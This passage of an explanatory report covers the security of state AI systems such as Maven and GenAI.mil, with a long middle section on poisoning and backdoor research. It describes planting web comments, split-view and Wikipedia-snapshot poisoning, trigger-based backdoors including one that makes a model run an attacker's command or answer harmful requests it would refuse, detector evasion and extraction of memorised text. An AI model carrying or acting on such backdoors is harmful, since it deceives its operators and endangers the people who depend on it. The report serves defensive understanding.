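# Security standards, data protection and vulnerabilities in AI systems used by states

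## What an AI system used by a state consists of, and what has to be protected

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort intelligence, find military targets, plan operations and do office work. Engineers build these systems from data, staff enter more every day, and the systems store much of it. AI security means protecting the confidentiality, integrity and availability of such a system and its data, from design to retirement. Much of this is ordinary computer security, such as passwords, encryption and locked server rooms. Some of it is specific to AI, because an AI system's behaviour depends partly on the data that went into it, and anyone who can tamper with that data may be able to change the behaviour.

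The best-documented examples are American because the United States publishes more about its systems than other governments do. In the autumn of 2026, some US agencies replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in their official names, under a presidential order that keeps the existing legal definition of AI (Giella, 2026, *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*). The Department of Defense now calls itself the Department of War.

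### Three systems and the data they take in

The Maven Smart System is the US military's main software for finding targets and deciding what to do about them. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that began in 2017, and the data company Palantir is its lead software integrator. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, is the fullest public account. Maven combines drone video, radar images, intercepted signals and written documents on one map. In 2024 the version at US Central Command, which covers the Middle East, drew on 179 separate data sources, and people in the industry told CSIS that the number has risen a lot since. Computer-vision models (programs that recognise objects in pictures) put a yellow box around each possible target, and a person checks the label. The user can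 then compare the available weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike, order the attack and watch the result without switching programs.

Maven also contains a large language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. Users can question it in plain English or give it their own documents. A former technology chief of the programme told the journalist Katrina Manson that such models can look for patterns across thousands of earlier detections.

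Pentagon officials said in September 2026 that Maven had more than 100,000 users, up from about 50,000 in January, and that it had helped US forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the war with Iran (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). That is about 340 targets a day. CSIS judges that the system can speed up targeting without loss of rigour, but the figures in its article cover speed and staffing (an exercise in which roughly 20 people matched a targeting cell of more than 2,000 from the Iraq war) and don't measure how often the labels are wrong. The range of data is also widening. The Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, now counts logistics, supply chains, force readiness and budgets among Maven's uses (Edwards, 2026, *Cameron Stanley*).

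GenAI.mil is a general assistant for staff, which the Pentagon announced in December 2025 for more than 3 million military members, civilian employees and contractors. It began with Google's Gemini, and OpenAI's ChatGPT and the Grok model were added in August 2026 (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). Staff use it for planning, policy, logistics and administration, so its data is whatever they type or upload. All three products hold the Pentagon's Impact Level 5 clearance, which covers sensitive information that is unclassified but not public. A single travel form is of little use to a spy, but a few hundred thousand of them, combined with the related drafts and supply plans, would show where people and equipment are going.

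Intelligence analysis tools handle the most secret material, and the agencies publish much less about them. The work draws on reports from recruited sources, satellite photographs and intercepted communications, according to *ai and expertise*, an article in the CIA's journal by a counterintelligence analyst who writes as William Martin. Analysts also use open-source intelligence, which is public material such as news and social media. An AI tool for this work might translate an intercept, search years of reports for a name, or summarise what several sources have said about the same missile site.

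Agencies are under strong pressure to adopt such tools quickly. John Ratcliffe, the CIA's director, said the agency could not wait for a risk-free approach because none exists (DiMolfetta, 2026, *CIA will take 'smart risks' and 'course correct' as it adopts AI*). A presidential memorandum of June 2026 orders faster adoption across all the national security agencies.

### From collection to retirement

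These systems look very different to their users, but they go through much the same stages. DoD (2025), the Pentagon's guide to managing cybersecurity risk in its AI systems, covers the stages from design and development through use and monitoring to decommissioning.

First, people collect data. Workers labelled at least 4 million images of warships and other military objects to train Maven's vision models, according to *Project Maven*, an encyclopedia article on the programme. Each label is one person's judgement, and that person can be wrong or dishonest. An attacker can also change what the model learns by altering the images or labels, which is called data poisoning.

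The next step is to train the model, which is essentially a very long calculation that turns an input (a picture, a question) into an output (a label, an answer). The calculation contains a huge number of adjustable values, called weights, which start close to random. Training software runs the model on an example, measures how far the output is from the right one, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. It repeats this many times across the whole collection. The result is a file of weights, and whoever holds that file can run the model.

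Training a model takes a great deal of computing power, which is harder to find when the data is classified. James Mazol, a senior Pentagon research official, said the department cannot use commercial data centres to train a model on such data, Harper reported. The department has asked Congress to pay for data centres that the government would own and contractors would run.

A government that wants to use a language model usually starts from a foundation model, a large model that a company has trained on broad data and that customers adapt to many tasks. Gemini and ChatGPT are built on such models. One way to adapt a foundation model is fine-tuning, which means training it a little further on a smaller, specialised collection, such as an agency's own past reports. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, and a model can sometimes reproduce pieces of its training data, so an agency that fine-tunes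 on secret reports should treat the new weights as secret too.

Retrieval is the other common method, and it does not change the model's weights. When a user asks a question, a search program finds passages that seem relevant in a store of documents and adds them to the model's input along with the question. The agency can update the store daily and withhold each document from users who lack clearance for it. But the store becomes part of the system, and a false document in it can cause a sound model to give a false answer.

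In the simplest case, the model's answer goes to a person, who decides what to do with it. In an AI agent, software passes the model's output to other programs, which might search a database, send a message or run code, and then returns the result to the model for the next step. Maven already includes a tool for building assistants that can use an organisation's information and software, according to CSIS. Someone may catch a chatbot's mistake when reading its answer, but an agent may already have changed a record or sent an email by the time anyone notices its mistake.

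Operators have to keep monitoring a system once it is in use, because its accuracy falls as conditions change from those in the training data, for example when an enemy repaints its vehicles. Engineers call this data drift. Monitoring requires logs of the system's inputs and outputs, and those logs contain sensitive data. DoD also recommends that owners review a system's outputs, at least at every re-authorisation, to decide whether its security category is still appropriate.

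To retire a system, its owner has to find and erase every copy of the data, the weights, the document store, the logs and the backups. Deleting a document from the training collection does not remove its influence from weights that already exist. The sequence also runs more than once. DoD notes that new training data, new models and new methods can all change a system while it is in service. A security check at the start therefore covers only the system as it was at that time.

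### Confidentiality, integrity and availability

Security specialists group the possible harms into three categories, which US law defines in Title 44 of the U.S. Code, *§ 3552. Definitions*.

Confidentiality means keeping information from people who are not authorised to see it. It can fail without a break-in, for example if an agency fine-tunes an assistant on reports from its spies and the assistant then reveals a spy's name to an employee who has no right to know it.

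Integrity is protection against improper change or destruction, and the legal definition includes authenticity, the assurance that information is genuine. If someone relabels a few thousand training pictures of missile launchers as lorries, the finished model may fail to mark launchers. This sort of failure is hard to notice because the software still runs normally and the screen looks fine.

Availability means timely and reliable access. An attacker can compromise it without reading or altering anything, for example by flooding a targeting platform with requests during an operation so that detections arrive after the target has moved.

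DoD treats confidentiality and integrity as the usual priorities for AI, and adds availability because forces in the field need information in time to act on it. The right balance depends on the mission. For example, availability matters less when GenAI.mil is used for travel forms, which can wait an afternoon.

### What counts as a national security system

The same section of the code sets apart a class of government computers called national security systems. The class covers information systems that an agency uses or operates, and those that a contractor or other organisation uses or operates on its behalf. A system belongs to it if its function, operation or use

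- involves intelligence activities,
- involves making or breaking codes for national security,
- has to do with commanding and controlling military forces,
- concerns equipment built into a weapon as an essential part of it, or
- is critical, in a direct way, to carrying out a military or intelligence mission.

A system is also a national security system if special procedures protect it at all times because it holds classified information. The one exception is that routine administrative and business systems, including those for payroll, finance, logistics and personnel, do not count as "critical" to a mission. This exception applies only to the "critical" ground, so a logistics system that is permanently under the procedures for classified information is still a national security system.

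Maven clearly meets the definition because it serves both intelligence and command, and it still does with budget data added. GenAI.mil's status is less clear. Much of what staff do with it looks like the routine administration that the exception describes, but the definition depends on what a system is for. The drafters had single-purpose programs in mind, and GenAI.mil is an assistant that people can use for almost anything.

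### What AI adds to ordinary cybersecurity

The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and helps defend US government systems, set up an Artificial Intelligence Security Center in September 2023. In April 2024 the centre published its first guidance, on deploying AI systems built by others, with the cybersecurity agencies of Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (NSA, 2024). The centre is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center. On its web page, *Super Intelligence Security Center*, NSA describes the centre's subject as protecting systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing".

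The phrase is a good short description. A model can learn the wrong thing from corrupted data, do the wrong thing in response to a misleading input, or reveal the wrong thing by including secret information in its answers. The phrase leaves out availability, which the NSA mentions immediately afterwards.

The agency presents AI security as an extension of existing secure software development, with more to protect: the training data and training software, the models and their abilities, and the whole process by which engineers build and update them. That is broadly right, but it gives too little weight to a difference in how errors can be corrected. If an ordinary program misreads map coordinates, a programmer can look for the faulty line, correct it, test the correction and send it to every user. If a vision model mistakes a certain civilian lorry for a missile launcher, the error comes from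 the combined effect of many weights, each set by many training examples, so there is no faulty line of code to correct.

Engineers can train a flawed model further on correct examples, but this may change its behaviour elsewhere, so they have to test everything again. They can add a filter to catch the known error, but the flaw stays in the model. Or they can retrain from scratch on clean data, if they can tell which data is clean. All three remedies are slower and less certain than a software patch, and they are possible only once somebody has noticed the problem.

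### Who attacks these systems, and why

Foreign intelligence services are the most capable and patient attackers. The NSA states that adversaries are already using and testing tools against AI systems to gain military and economic advantage, but its page gives no cases. Such a service would presumably want to read the stored intelligence and the users' questions, which show what the other side does not yet know. A copy of the weights would save it the cost of training and let it study the model's blind spots in private. In wartime, it might prefer to corrupt the system so that its own country's launchers go undetected, and, as with theft, it would gain by keeping the attack hidden.

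An insider already has a valid password. Some insiders want money or revenge, some act for a foreign intelligence service, and many mean no harm but paste a file into the wrong window by mistake. More than 100,000 people use Maven and over 3 million are eligible to use GenAI.mil, so those who write the access rules have to assume that some users will be careless and a few disloyal. Fewer people label data or maintain the model weights, but each of them can do more damage.

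Criminals mostly want money. They steal personal data to sell, or lock a system and demand payment to release it, which is an attack on availability. They may also sell what they find to a government, which makes it hard to distinguish them from a foreign intelligence service.

The victim often cannot tell which of these it is facing. In November 2026, *CIA, ODNI unclassified intelligence system hacked* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported a breach of an unclassified system at the CIA and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Analysts used the system to examine open-source intelligence. *ARTEX AI hacking framework reportedly used in breach of CIA and ODNI* (Bureau of AI) reported that the intruders are believed to have used ARTEX, an AI tool that carries out trial break-ins on its own. The FBI had warned 11 days before the news broke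 that malicious actors were using the tool. Classified systems were reportedly not affected. It remained unknown who the intruders were and what, if anything, they took.

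## Corrupted and outdated data, and how to keep data intact

An attacker can change how an AI model behaves without breaking into the computer that runs it. Leaving false data where the model's builders will collect it and train on it may be enough. Training data can also cause harm without an attacker if it becomes outdated as the world changes.

### Who can insert false data

Foundation models learn from huge amounts of text copied from the public web, where many pages let strangers post comments, so an attacker can try to corrupt training data by planting comments. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) estimated how often a planted comment would reach a training collection. Of the 181,857 pages they checked from Common Crawl, a public web archive that many developers train on, 3.4% had comment sections. In saved copies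 of such pages, they replaced real comments with planted ones, then ran the copies through the software that one open project uses to extract and filter its text. About 72% of the planted comments survived extraction, and 5.5% of those survived the filters. Multiplying the three figures (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) gives about 0.13% of pages, or roughly one in 750.

Image collections can also be corrupted after they are published. A published collection is often just a list of web addresses with captions, and each developer downloads the pictures afresh. When the owner of an address lets it lapse, anyone can buy it and put a different picture there. Security researchers call this split-view poisoning, because the person who made the list and the developer who uses it see different things. An effective attack costs roughly $1,000 in many cases, and as little as $60 for the image collection COYO-700M,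 according to NSA's *AI Data Security* (2025), which the agency issued with the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the national cyber security centres of Britain, Australia and New Zealand.

Wikipedia publishes a copy of its text twice a month at known times, so a vandal can insert false text into a page shortly before the copy is made. The false text stays in the copy even if an editor corrects the live page minutes later. The NSA cites an estimate that attackers could poison as much as 6.5% of Wikipedia this way.

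A government's own data collections are harder for outsiders to reach, but many people handle them. Workers labelled millions of images for Maven, and a single contractor among them could have repeatedly marked missile launchers as lorries. Engineers with inside access can do more damage. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall et al., 2026), the final report on a programme about hidden behaviour in AI models run by IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, cites a reported case at ByteDance, the Chinese company behind TikTok, where an intern allegedly sabotaged model training by altering code. An enemy could also feed staged pictures to a captured drone or ground sensor, or park decoys where a working one will record them. Decoys can directly fool a trained model, which is a separate kind of attack, but they also distort the next version if the agency trains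 it on the footage.

### How training turns false data into behaviour

An attacker who wants launchers with a blue square on the roof to go unmarked can add a few hundred pictures of such launchers to the training data, each labelled "lorry". When the model outputs "launcher" for one of these pictures, the training software adjusts the weights to make "lorry" more likely. The thousands of ordinary launcher pictures are still labelled correctly and shift the weights the other way. Only the blue square distinguishes the two groups, so over many repetitions the training software reduces the error on both by linking the square to "lorry" and leaving everything else unchanged.

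The result is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger, here the square, is present. Reese and colleagues describe attacks in which the trigger is an ordinary feature already in the picture, such as a red car, so the attacker changes only the labels. In other attacks, every training example looks correct to a human checker. Models also learn similar shortcuts by accident, such as treating grass as a sign of a cow because cows usually stand on grass. An enemy who discovers such a shortcut can use it without having poisoned any data.

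General damage works differently. If the attacker mislabels launchers at random, the model becomes worse at recognising all launchers, and any ordinary test will show it. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, measured this sort of harm in language models. They used perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely next words among which a model is choosing, so lower is better. They compared the perplexity of a poisoned model with that of a clean twin on the same clean text:

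Δ = (poisoned perplexity ÷ clean perplexity) − 1

The damage Δ followed a power law, Δ ≈ C × εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the training data and C and a are constants for a given model and stage of training. Simple theory predicts that a equals 2, because a well-trained model is at a minimum of its error, a little poison moves it a distance proportional to ε, and near a minimum the error rises with the square of the distance. The measured exponents were not whole numbers. Halder and colleagues attribute this to the large amount of information that rare examples carry. Their theory allows exponents below 2, which would mean that a small amount of poison does more harm than the simple theory predicts. In either case, the general damage fades as the poisoned share shrinks, whereas a backdoor can work reliably with too little poison to change the model's ordinary scores.

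### How little poison is enough

Earlier experiments assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the training data, such as 0.1%. For a large model that is a huge amount of text, so larger models seemed harder to poison. In October 2025, Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters (weights), using about 20 tokens (pieces of words) per parameter, a common ratio of data to model size. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount, for eight combinations of model and data. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random places into the training data for each combination and repeated each setup three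 times, for 72 models in all.

Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by a trigger phrase and several hundred random tokens. A model trained on these documents could learn to produce gibberish after the trigger. To test this, the researchers gave each finished model 300 ordinary passages, with and without the trigger, and measured the perplexity of what it wrote next. An increase of 50 meant the text was visibly broken. With 250 poisoned documents, the trigger raised perplexity by more than 200 in every size of model, but with 100 the attack failed.

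The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, so 250 of them came to 420,000 tokens. As a share of the training data, that is

- for the 13-billion-parameter model, 420,000 ÷ 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%, or about one token in 620,000;
- for the 600-million-parameter model, 420,000 ÷ 12 billion = 0.0035%, or about one token in 29,000.

The attack worked about as well even though the planted documents' share of the collection fell more than twentyfold. If the attack had required 0.1% of the larger collection, the attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of that length.

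The pattern also held for a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German, and for fine-tuning, which matters more to an agency that adapts a bought model to its own files. In the fine-tuning tests, the trigger made a model answer harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 hardly changed how many poisoned ones the attack needed. Souly and colleagues point out that developers often get fine-tuning data from outside contractors, whom an adversary could infiltrate, but add that researchers have studied this route less than poisoning through the web.

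The main experiment is limited because the backdoor only produced gibberish. This is an attack on availability, but staff would notice it the first time it happened. The team also did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) rightly warns against concluding that 250 documents could make a leading model leak secrets.

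In a follow-up from October 2026, *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues trained three models of up to 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens of web text. They then turned the models into agents that type commands on a computer, using clean data at every later stage. The poison linked a trigger to a command that downloads and runs a program from the attacker's address. One trigger was any file path containing a particular company's name, so the victim's own request would set it off. An attacker targeting a ministry could presumably choose a folder name that only the ministry's computers use.

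With 0.1% of the training text poisoned, the 4-billion-parameter agent produced the attacker's command on 92.7% of the test requests that contained such a path, compared with 51.9% for the middle model and 13.1% for the smallest. The scoring favored the attacker, since the researchers gave the agent 32 tries at each request and counted a single success as enough, reasoning that an agent in service meets the trigger many times. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols hidden in material attached to the request, the attack worked on only 10.5%.

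In this experiment, 0.1% of the collection was about 500,000 documents, 2,000 times the number that was enough to make a model produce gibberish. The team tested smaller numbers only with the rare string, in one training run each. The attack succeeded 1.4% of the time with 2,500 documents and 0.8% with 50,000, so the exact figures at this level mean little. The finding that a few hundred documents are enough whatever the model's size therefore holds for simple behaviour, but the evidence so far suggests that getting a model to run an attacker's program takes far more.

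Whether comment spam is a practical route depends on those numbers. Graf and colleagues calculate that planting 250 documents would take attempts on between 100,000 and 1 million web pages, which is feasible with automated posting. By the same arithmetic, planting 500,000 documents would take attempts on nearly 400 million. Even the lower estimate probably understates the effort required, because the planted comments averaged under 40 words and the documents in the gibberish experiment were dozens of times longer.

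Graf and colleagues also tested whether such comments could shift a model's opinions, for example towards Boeing and against Airbus. In a model with 1.3 billion parameters, poisoning 0.1% of the tokens raised the rate at which it favoured the attacker's choice from 52.5% to 71.5%. Fine-tuning on clean conversations reduced the gap to under 3 points, and reduced it more in large models than in small ones. The command-running backdoor, by contrast, grew stronger with model size. A vague preference may be easier to train away than a fixed response to a fixed cue, but this explanation is a guess because the two teams used different models and methods.

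All of these counts come from language models, and they don't transfer to a vision model that learns from labelled aerial photographs. There is also little sign of such attacks outside the laboratory. Reese and colleagues ran TrojAI's detectors on models from public repositories and found no coordinated attack on widely used systems. They write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild". This is only mildly reassuring, because their own tests show that the detectors miss a good deal.

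### Data drift

In war, the season, the terrain and the enemy can all cause data drift. A vision model trained on summer pictures of tanks in a desert may have to find them in a winter forest, where shadows are longer and snow may cover the engines. Enemy crews hang netting over their vehicles or weld cages on top to stop drones, and a commander who used to move tanks in columns starts sending them out in pairs at night.

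Drift can also start in the systems that supply a model's data, as in NSA's example of a data feed that switches from miles to kilometres. NSA's list of causes also includes kinds of data that are new to the model and changes in what a familiar pattern means. After two organisations merge, for instance, staff open files they didn't open before, and a security model may wrongly flag this as spying.

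Operators who see accuracy fall need to know whether the cause is drift or an attack. According to NSA, gradual change is more likely to be drift, and abrupt, dramatic change is more likely to be an attack. This is a reasonable first guess in an office but a weak one in a war, where drift can also be abrupt. The first heavy snowfall alters every picture overnight, an army can put up netting in a weekend, and a switch from miles to kilometres changes the data at once. Attacks can also be gradual. Reese and colleagues mention spammers who tried to shift Gmail's filter little by little. A backdoor causes no fall in accuracy until somebody uses it.

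Engineers can learn more by running the model again on labelled pictures they have kept locked away since before it entered service. If it scores as well as it did then, the model is probably intact and its inputs have changed. If the score has dropped, something has altered the weights or the software around them. Operators can then sort the recent errors by sensor, date and labeller to help find the cause, since snow would affect every camera in a valley but a hijacked feed would affect only one.

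The usual way to correct drift is to retrain the model on recent data, but retraining can also introduce new poisoned data. An enemy who knows that a model is retrained each month on the previous month's footage can time its decoys accordingly, just as a vandal can edit Wikipedia shortly before it is copied for training data. For this reason, the NSA wants agencies to protect new data and user feedback to the same standard as the original training data, and to test the system again each time they add any.

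### Keeping data as it was

The NSA's May 2025 guidance makes ten recommendations for protecting AI data and is meant especially for the Department of Defense, its contractors and the owners of national security systems (NSA, 2025). The recommendations are advisory, and the binding rules are in the standards for government systems. The first three deal directly with whether data is genuine and unaltered.

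The first step is to choose reliable sources and, as far as possible, use only authoritative ones. No authority vouches for text and pictures collected from the open web, so NSA suggests trusting an item only if it appears on many independent sites, since an attacker would then have to poison them all. It advises organisations that lack the resources to check web data not to use it for now. Few governments that want a capable language model can follow that advice, because the available commercial models were trained on web data. They can instead ask the developer to certify that the training data contained no known compromised material, but a developer could do so in good faith and still have missed 250 poisoned documents. Official sources can also contain false information. An intelligence archive, for example, may hold years of reports from a double agent.

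The second recommendation is to check data with cryptographic hashes. A hash is a short string of characters that a program calculates from a file, and changing even one pixel of a picture produces a completely different string. The maker of an image collection can publish a hash beside each web address. A developer who downloads a picture recalculates the hash and discards the picture if the two differ, which protects against someone who buys an expired domain and replaces the pictures. Hashes can't detect a picture that was already false when its hash was calculated. They also work badly for web pages, which often change for innocent reasons, and freshly crawled data has no original version to compare with.

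An attacker who can replace both the file and the published hash gets past this check, which is one reason for the third recommendation, digital signatures. The signer uses a secret key to produce a code from the data, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the code matches the data. The NSA recommends signing the original data, having each later revision signed by the person who made it, and using signature methods that would withstand attack by a quantum computer. A valid signature proves that somebody with the right key signed the data and that it has not changed since, but not that the data is accurate. If a contractor labels a launcher as a lorry and then signs the work, the signature is still valid, as is one made with a stolen key.

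Signatures are more useful as part of a provenance record, a verifiable history of where each item came from and who has changed it. In its first recommendation, NSA describes a signed database where users can add entries but nobody can alter old ones without being detected. If an engineer crops a photograph for training, the cropped version is added as a new entry with a note of the change. Before each training run, the software checks the database's certificate, and if the check fails, the engineers stop the run and audit the data. The record is most useful after something has gone wrong. If a labeller turns out to be dishonest, for example, engineers can use it to find every picture he handled and work out which models were trained on them.

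For photographs and video, the agencies also recommend content credentials, which are signed notes attached to a file about its origin and edits. They say these notes cannot establish whether the content is "true", and the same limit applies to provenance records in general. If an enemy stages a scene in front of a drone, the record will correctly show that the footage came from that drone, but not that the scene was staged. In intelligence work, provenance records also create a risk, because a complete record of who supplied which report would be very valuable to a spy.

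The remaining seven recommendations protect the machines, files and people around the data.

| Recommendation | What it asks for | What gets past it |
|---|---|---|
| 4. Trusted infrastructure | Process data in isolated, protected parts of a computer, on a network that keeps checking every user and device | Data that was false on arrival |
| 5. Classification and access control | Sort data by sensitivity, limit who can reach it, and generally classify a system's output at the level of its input | A dishonest person whose job requires access |
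| 6. Encryption | Scramble data in storage, in transit and during processing | False data, which encrypts as well as true data |
| 7. Secure storage | Use storage devices that meet a federal standard for cryptographic equipment (FIPS 140-3) | Anyone who logs in with valid rights |
| 8. Privacy-preserving techniques | Mask personal details, limit what a model can reveal about one record, or train at several sites without pooling their data | Poison from one of the sites, which is harder to spot when nobody can inspect all the data |
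| 9. Secure deletion | Wipe drives before reusing or scrapping them | The influence that the data has already had on a model's weights |
| 10. Regular risk assessment | Repeat the search for new threats and weak points | Whatever the assessors do not think to look for |

Most of these measures would appear in guidance for any sensitive database. They make it much harder for an outsider to alter data that an agency already holds, but they do little about data that was bad from the start.

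### Looking for poison in the data and the model

The next defence is filtering. NSA recommends removing duplicates and using software that flags statistically unusual items, but it concedes that filtering web-scale data is a "best-effort endeavor". In the comment study, filters designed to judge quality barely distinguished planted comments from natural ones, passing 5.5% of the planted comments and 7.2% of the natural ones. Hu and colleagues got their best results from poison written in ordinary prose, such as a note about a routine software fix that mentions the trigger and the command in passing. Some developers have a model rewrite web text before training on it. Graf and colleagues found that this removed gibberish and repeated instructions but kept about two-thirds of the planted false claims.

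A filter still makes an attack harder. If 250 documents have to get through and the filter catches nine in ten, the attacker must plant 2,500. Graf and colleagues suggest improving filters by removing comments, giving lower scores to pages where anyone can post without logging in, and comparing copies of a page from different dates. With military data, however, a filter that discards statistically unusual items may remove the pictures most useful for training the model, such as the first photographs of a new enemy vehicle.

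Engineers also test a finished model on held-out data, which are examples kept out of training. This catches drift and clumsy poisoning. It won't catch a labeller's consistent error if the same labeller prepared the test, and it is almost useless against a backdoor because the test set would have to contain the trigger. The 4-billion-parameter models that Hu and colleagues poisoned scored 58.5% on general tests before being turned into agents, compared with 58.3% for the clean model. The finished agents never produced the attacker's command on a standard set of ordinary requests.

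Researchers have therefore built tools that search for backdoors directly. TrojAI tried two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in a model's weights without running the model. It is quick and works best on small models when the examiner has other models for comparison, but in large models the traces of a backdoor become too faint. Trigger inversion searches for an input that makes the model misbehave. Reese and colleagues judge it the more successful approach, but it needs far more computing power, and large language models have too many possible input texts for a thorough search.

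They also tested detectors on weak backdoors, which fire only some of the time. Performance fell only slightly on question-answering models, but the results were much worse on 12 large language models. The four best detectors had all scored perfectly on strong backdoors, but their results on weak ones varied widely, and the worst did no better than guessing. Twelve models is a small sample, but a weak backdoor may be enough for an attacker who can try repeatedly.

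Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on the tendency of poisoned models to memorise the data used to poison them. When given the special markers that normally frame a conversation, such a model may write out fragments of the documents that planted the backdoor, including the trigger. The scanner collects these fragments and tests whether any of them draws the model's attention away from the rest of a request and makes its answer unusually predictable. Part of a trigger is often enough to activate the backdoor, which makes the search easier. Microsoft tested the scanner on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports few false alarms. The scanner needs the model's weights, so customers who can reach a model only through a company's servers cannot use it. It works best when the trigger always produces the same fixed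 output.

Triggers that consist of a topic or a tone are harder to find. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) reports a test of whether a poisoned model's free outputs reveal that it is poisoned. Obsessive writing about Harry Potter triggered the backdoor, and only one of 512 free outputs was related to that trigger.

An attacker who knows how a detector works can design a backdoor to evade it. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) read part of the trigger phrase directly from the weights in 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models. The method succeeded in 0 of 16 cases when the attacker adapted to it, and the backdoors were no weaker. A fair test must also give the examiner only the information a real defender would have. Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) published about 800 poisoned models for this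 purpose in *ToxScreen*. The examiner gets the weights and knows what kind of misbehaviour to worry about, but has no training data or clean model for comparison and can't be sure that anything is wrong.

If a search finds a backdoor, the owner has to repair or replace the model. Further training on clean data helps somewhat. Souly and colleagues found that it slowly weakened the language-switching backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had mixed in the poisoned data. But the agents with the command-running backdoor kept it through three further stages of clean training. Reese and colleagues call complete removal an unsolved problem. They also cite research in which training a model against its own bad behaviour sometimes taught it to recognise the trigger more precisely, which made the backdoor harder to detect.

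Some advice in the May 2025 guidance looks weaker in light of these experiments. The NSA suggests adding clean examples during training to "outnumber" the poisoned ones until they no longer affect the model. Five months later, the Anthropic and UK team found that more than 20 times as much clean data made almost no difference. The agencies also recommend running several distinct models and taking the majority answer. This is sound if the models really are distinct, but three assistants built on the same foundation model would share any backdoor in it.

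Retraining from scratch is the surest repair, and a good provenance record shows engineers which data to leave out. An agency can retrain its own vision model, but usually not a foundation model, because the supplier holds the training data and would have to pay for the retraining. Hu and colleagues consider checks on an agent's actions the more practical defence. Whatever the trigger, the agent still has to issue a command, which other software or a person can inspect before it runs.

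## What a trained model can reveal, and how to limit it

Besides poisoning, states have to worry that a model can disclose parts of its training data. In March 2026 the Pentagon was planning to let companies such as OpenAI and xAI train versions of their models on classified data, according to The Decoder's *Pentagon plans to let AI companies train models on classified data*. Until then, language models on classified networks had used such data only to answer questions. Under the plan, a copy of a company's model would learn from surveillance reports and battlefield assessments inside an accredited data centre, after a trial with unclassified material such as commercial satellite pictures.

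The difference between training a model on a document and giving it the document in a conversation matters because training data shapes the weights, and everyone who later uses the model uses those weights. A document given only in a conversation leaves no trace outside the logs once the conversation ends.

### Memorised text

A language model writes by assigning a probability to every possible next token and choosing among the likely ones. Suppose an agency fine-tunes a model on its own reports, and one report says that a source meets his handler at a certain petrol station. An ordinary model completing that sentence would spread its probability over thousands of places. If the fine-tuned model puts nearly all of it on the right petrol station, it has memorised the sentence. Extraction means getting the model to write out memorised text, and an attacker needs little more than an account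 and a guess at how the text begins.

Researchers extracted training text from GPT-2 in 2021, and by 2023 others had extracted it from ChatGPT with simple, repetitive prompts. Those models are long out of date. The usual test gives a model 50 tokens of known training text and checks whether it continues word for word. But a good model can also predict the end of many sentences that were not in its training data, and many of the early tests had no baseline to account for this.

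*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) supplied the baseline by running the same test on text written after the model's training had ended. The study used OLMo 2 32B, an open model whose training data is public, with 5,000 Wikipedia passages from before the cutoff and 5,000 from after it. When the model had to produce the next 10 tokens, it got 7.54% of the older passages right and about 1.8% of the newer ones, so good guessing could account for roughly a quarter of the apparent leaks. For 50 tokens, the figures were 0.74% and 0.04%.

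The team then looked at the probability the model gave each passage, instead of requiring an exact match, and set the threshold high enough that the test would wrongly flag only about one unseen passage in 1,000 (a false-positive rate of about 0.1%). By this stricter standard, the model had memorised 2.64% of the older 50-token passages.

A model can memorise much more of a single book. Cooper and colleagues measured how much of whole books Meta's open model Llama 3.1 70B had memorised, using a later book by the same author as the baseline for each. The model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* and 31.3% of *We Were Eight Years in Power*, but almost nothing of *Killer Instinct*.

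Users will never see most of that text. If a passage has probability p, the chance of seeing it at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance within 100,000 attempts, p must be at least about 0.00003, and only 12.3% of *The Da Vinci Code* met that threshold. For the least likely memorised passages, p is around 10⁻²¹. Someone making a thousand attempts a second would need nearly seven times the age of the universe to have a 95% chance of seeing such a passage.

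Companies add safeguards to their products to stop this kind of copying, with mixed success. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered long stretches of novels from commercial models in 2025, although most of their attempts produced 10% of a book or less.

How much a model memorises of famous novels is a poor guide to how much it would memorise of an agency's files. Models probably memorise so much of a bestseller because the web holds many copies and quotations of it, while a secret report may occur only once in a collection. But an agency that fine-tunes a model trains it on a small collection, usually going through it several times, and repetition increases memorisation.

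Even a passage the model is very unlikely to produce can still reveal something, because anyone who holds the weights can calculate its probability p directly, without waiting for the text to appear. This doesn't help a thief discover an unknown report, but a thief who already has a copy can tell that the model trained on it.

### Membership inference and model inversion

Membership inference means working out from a model's behaviour whether a given record was in its training data. The attacker needs the record, or something very close to it, and a way to measure how well the model predicts it. The attack gives only a yes or no answer, which may be wrong.

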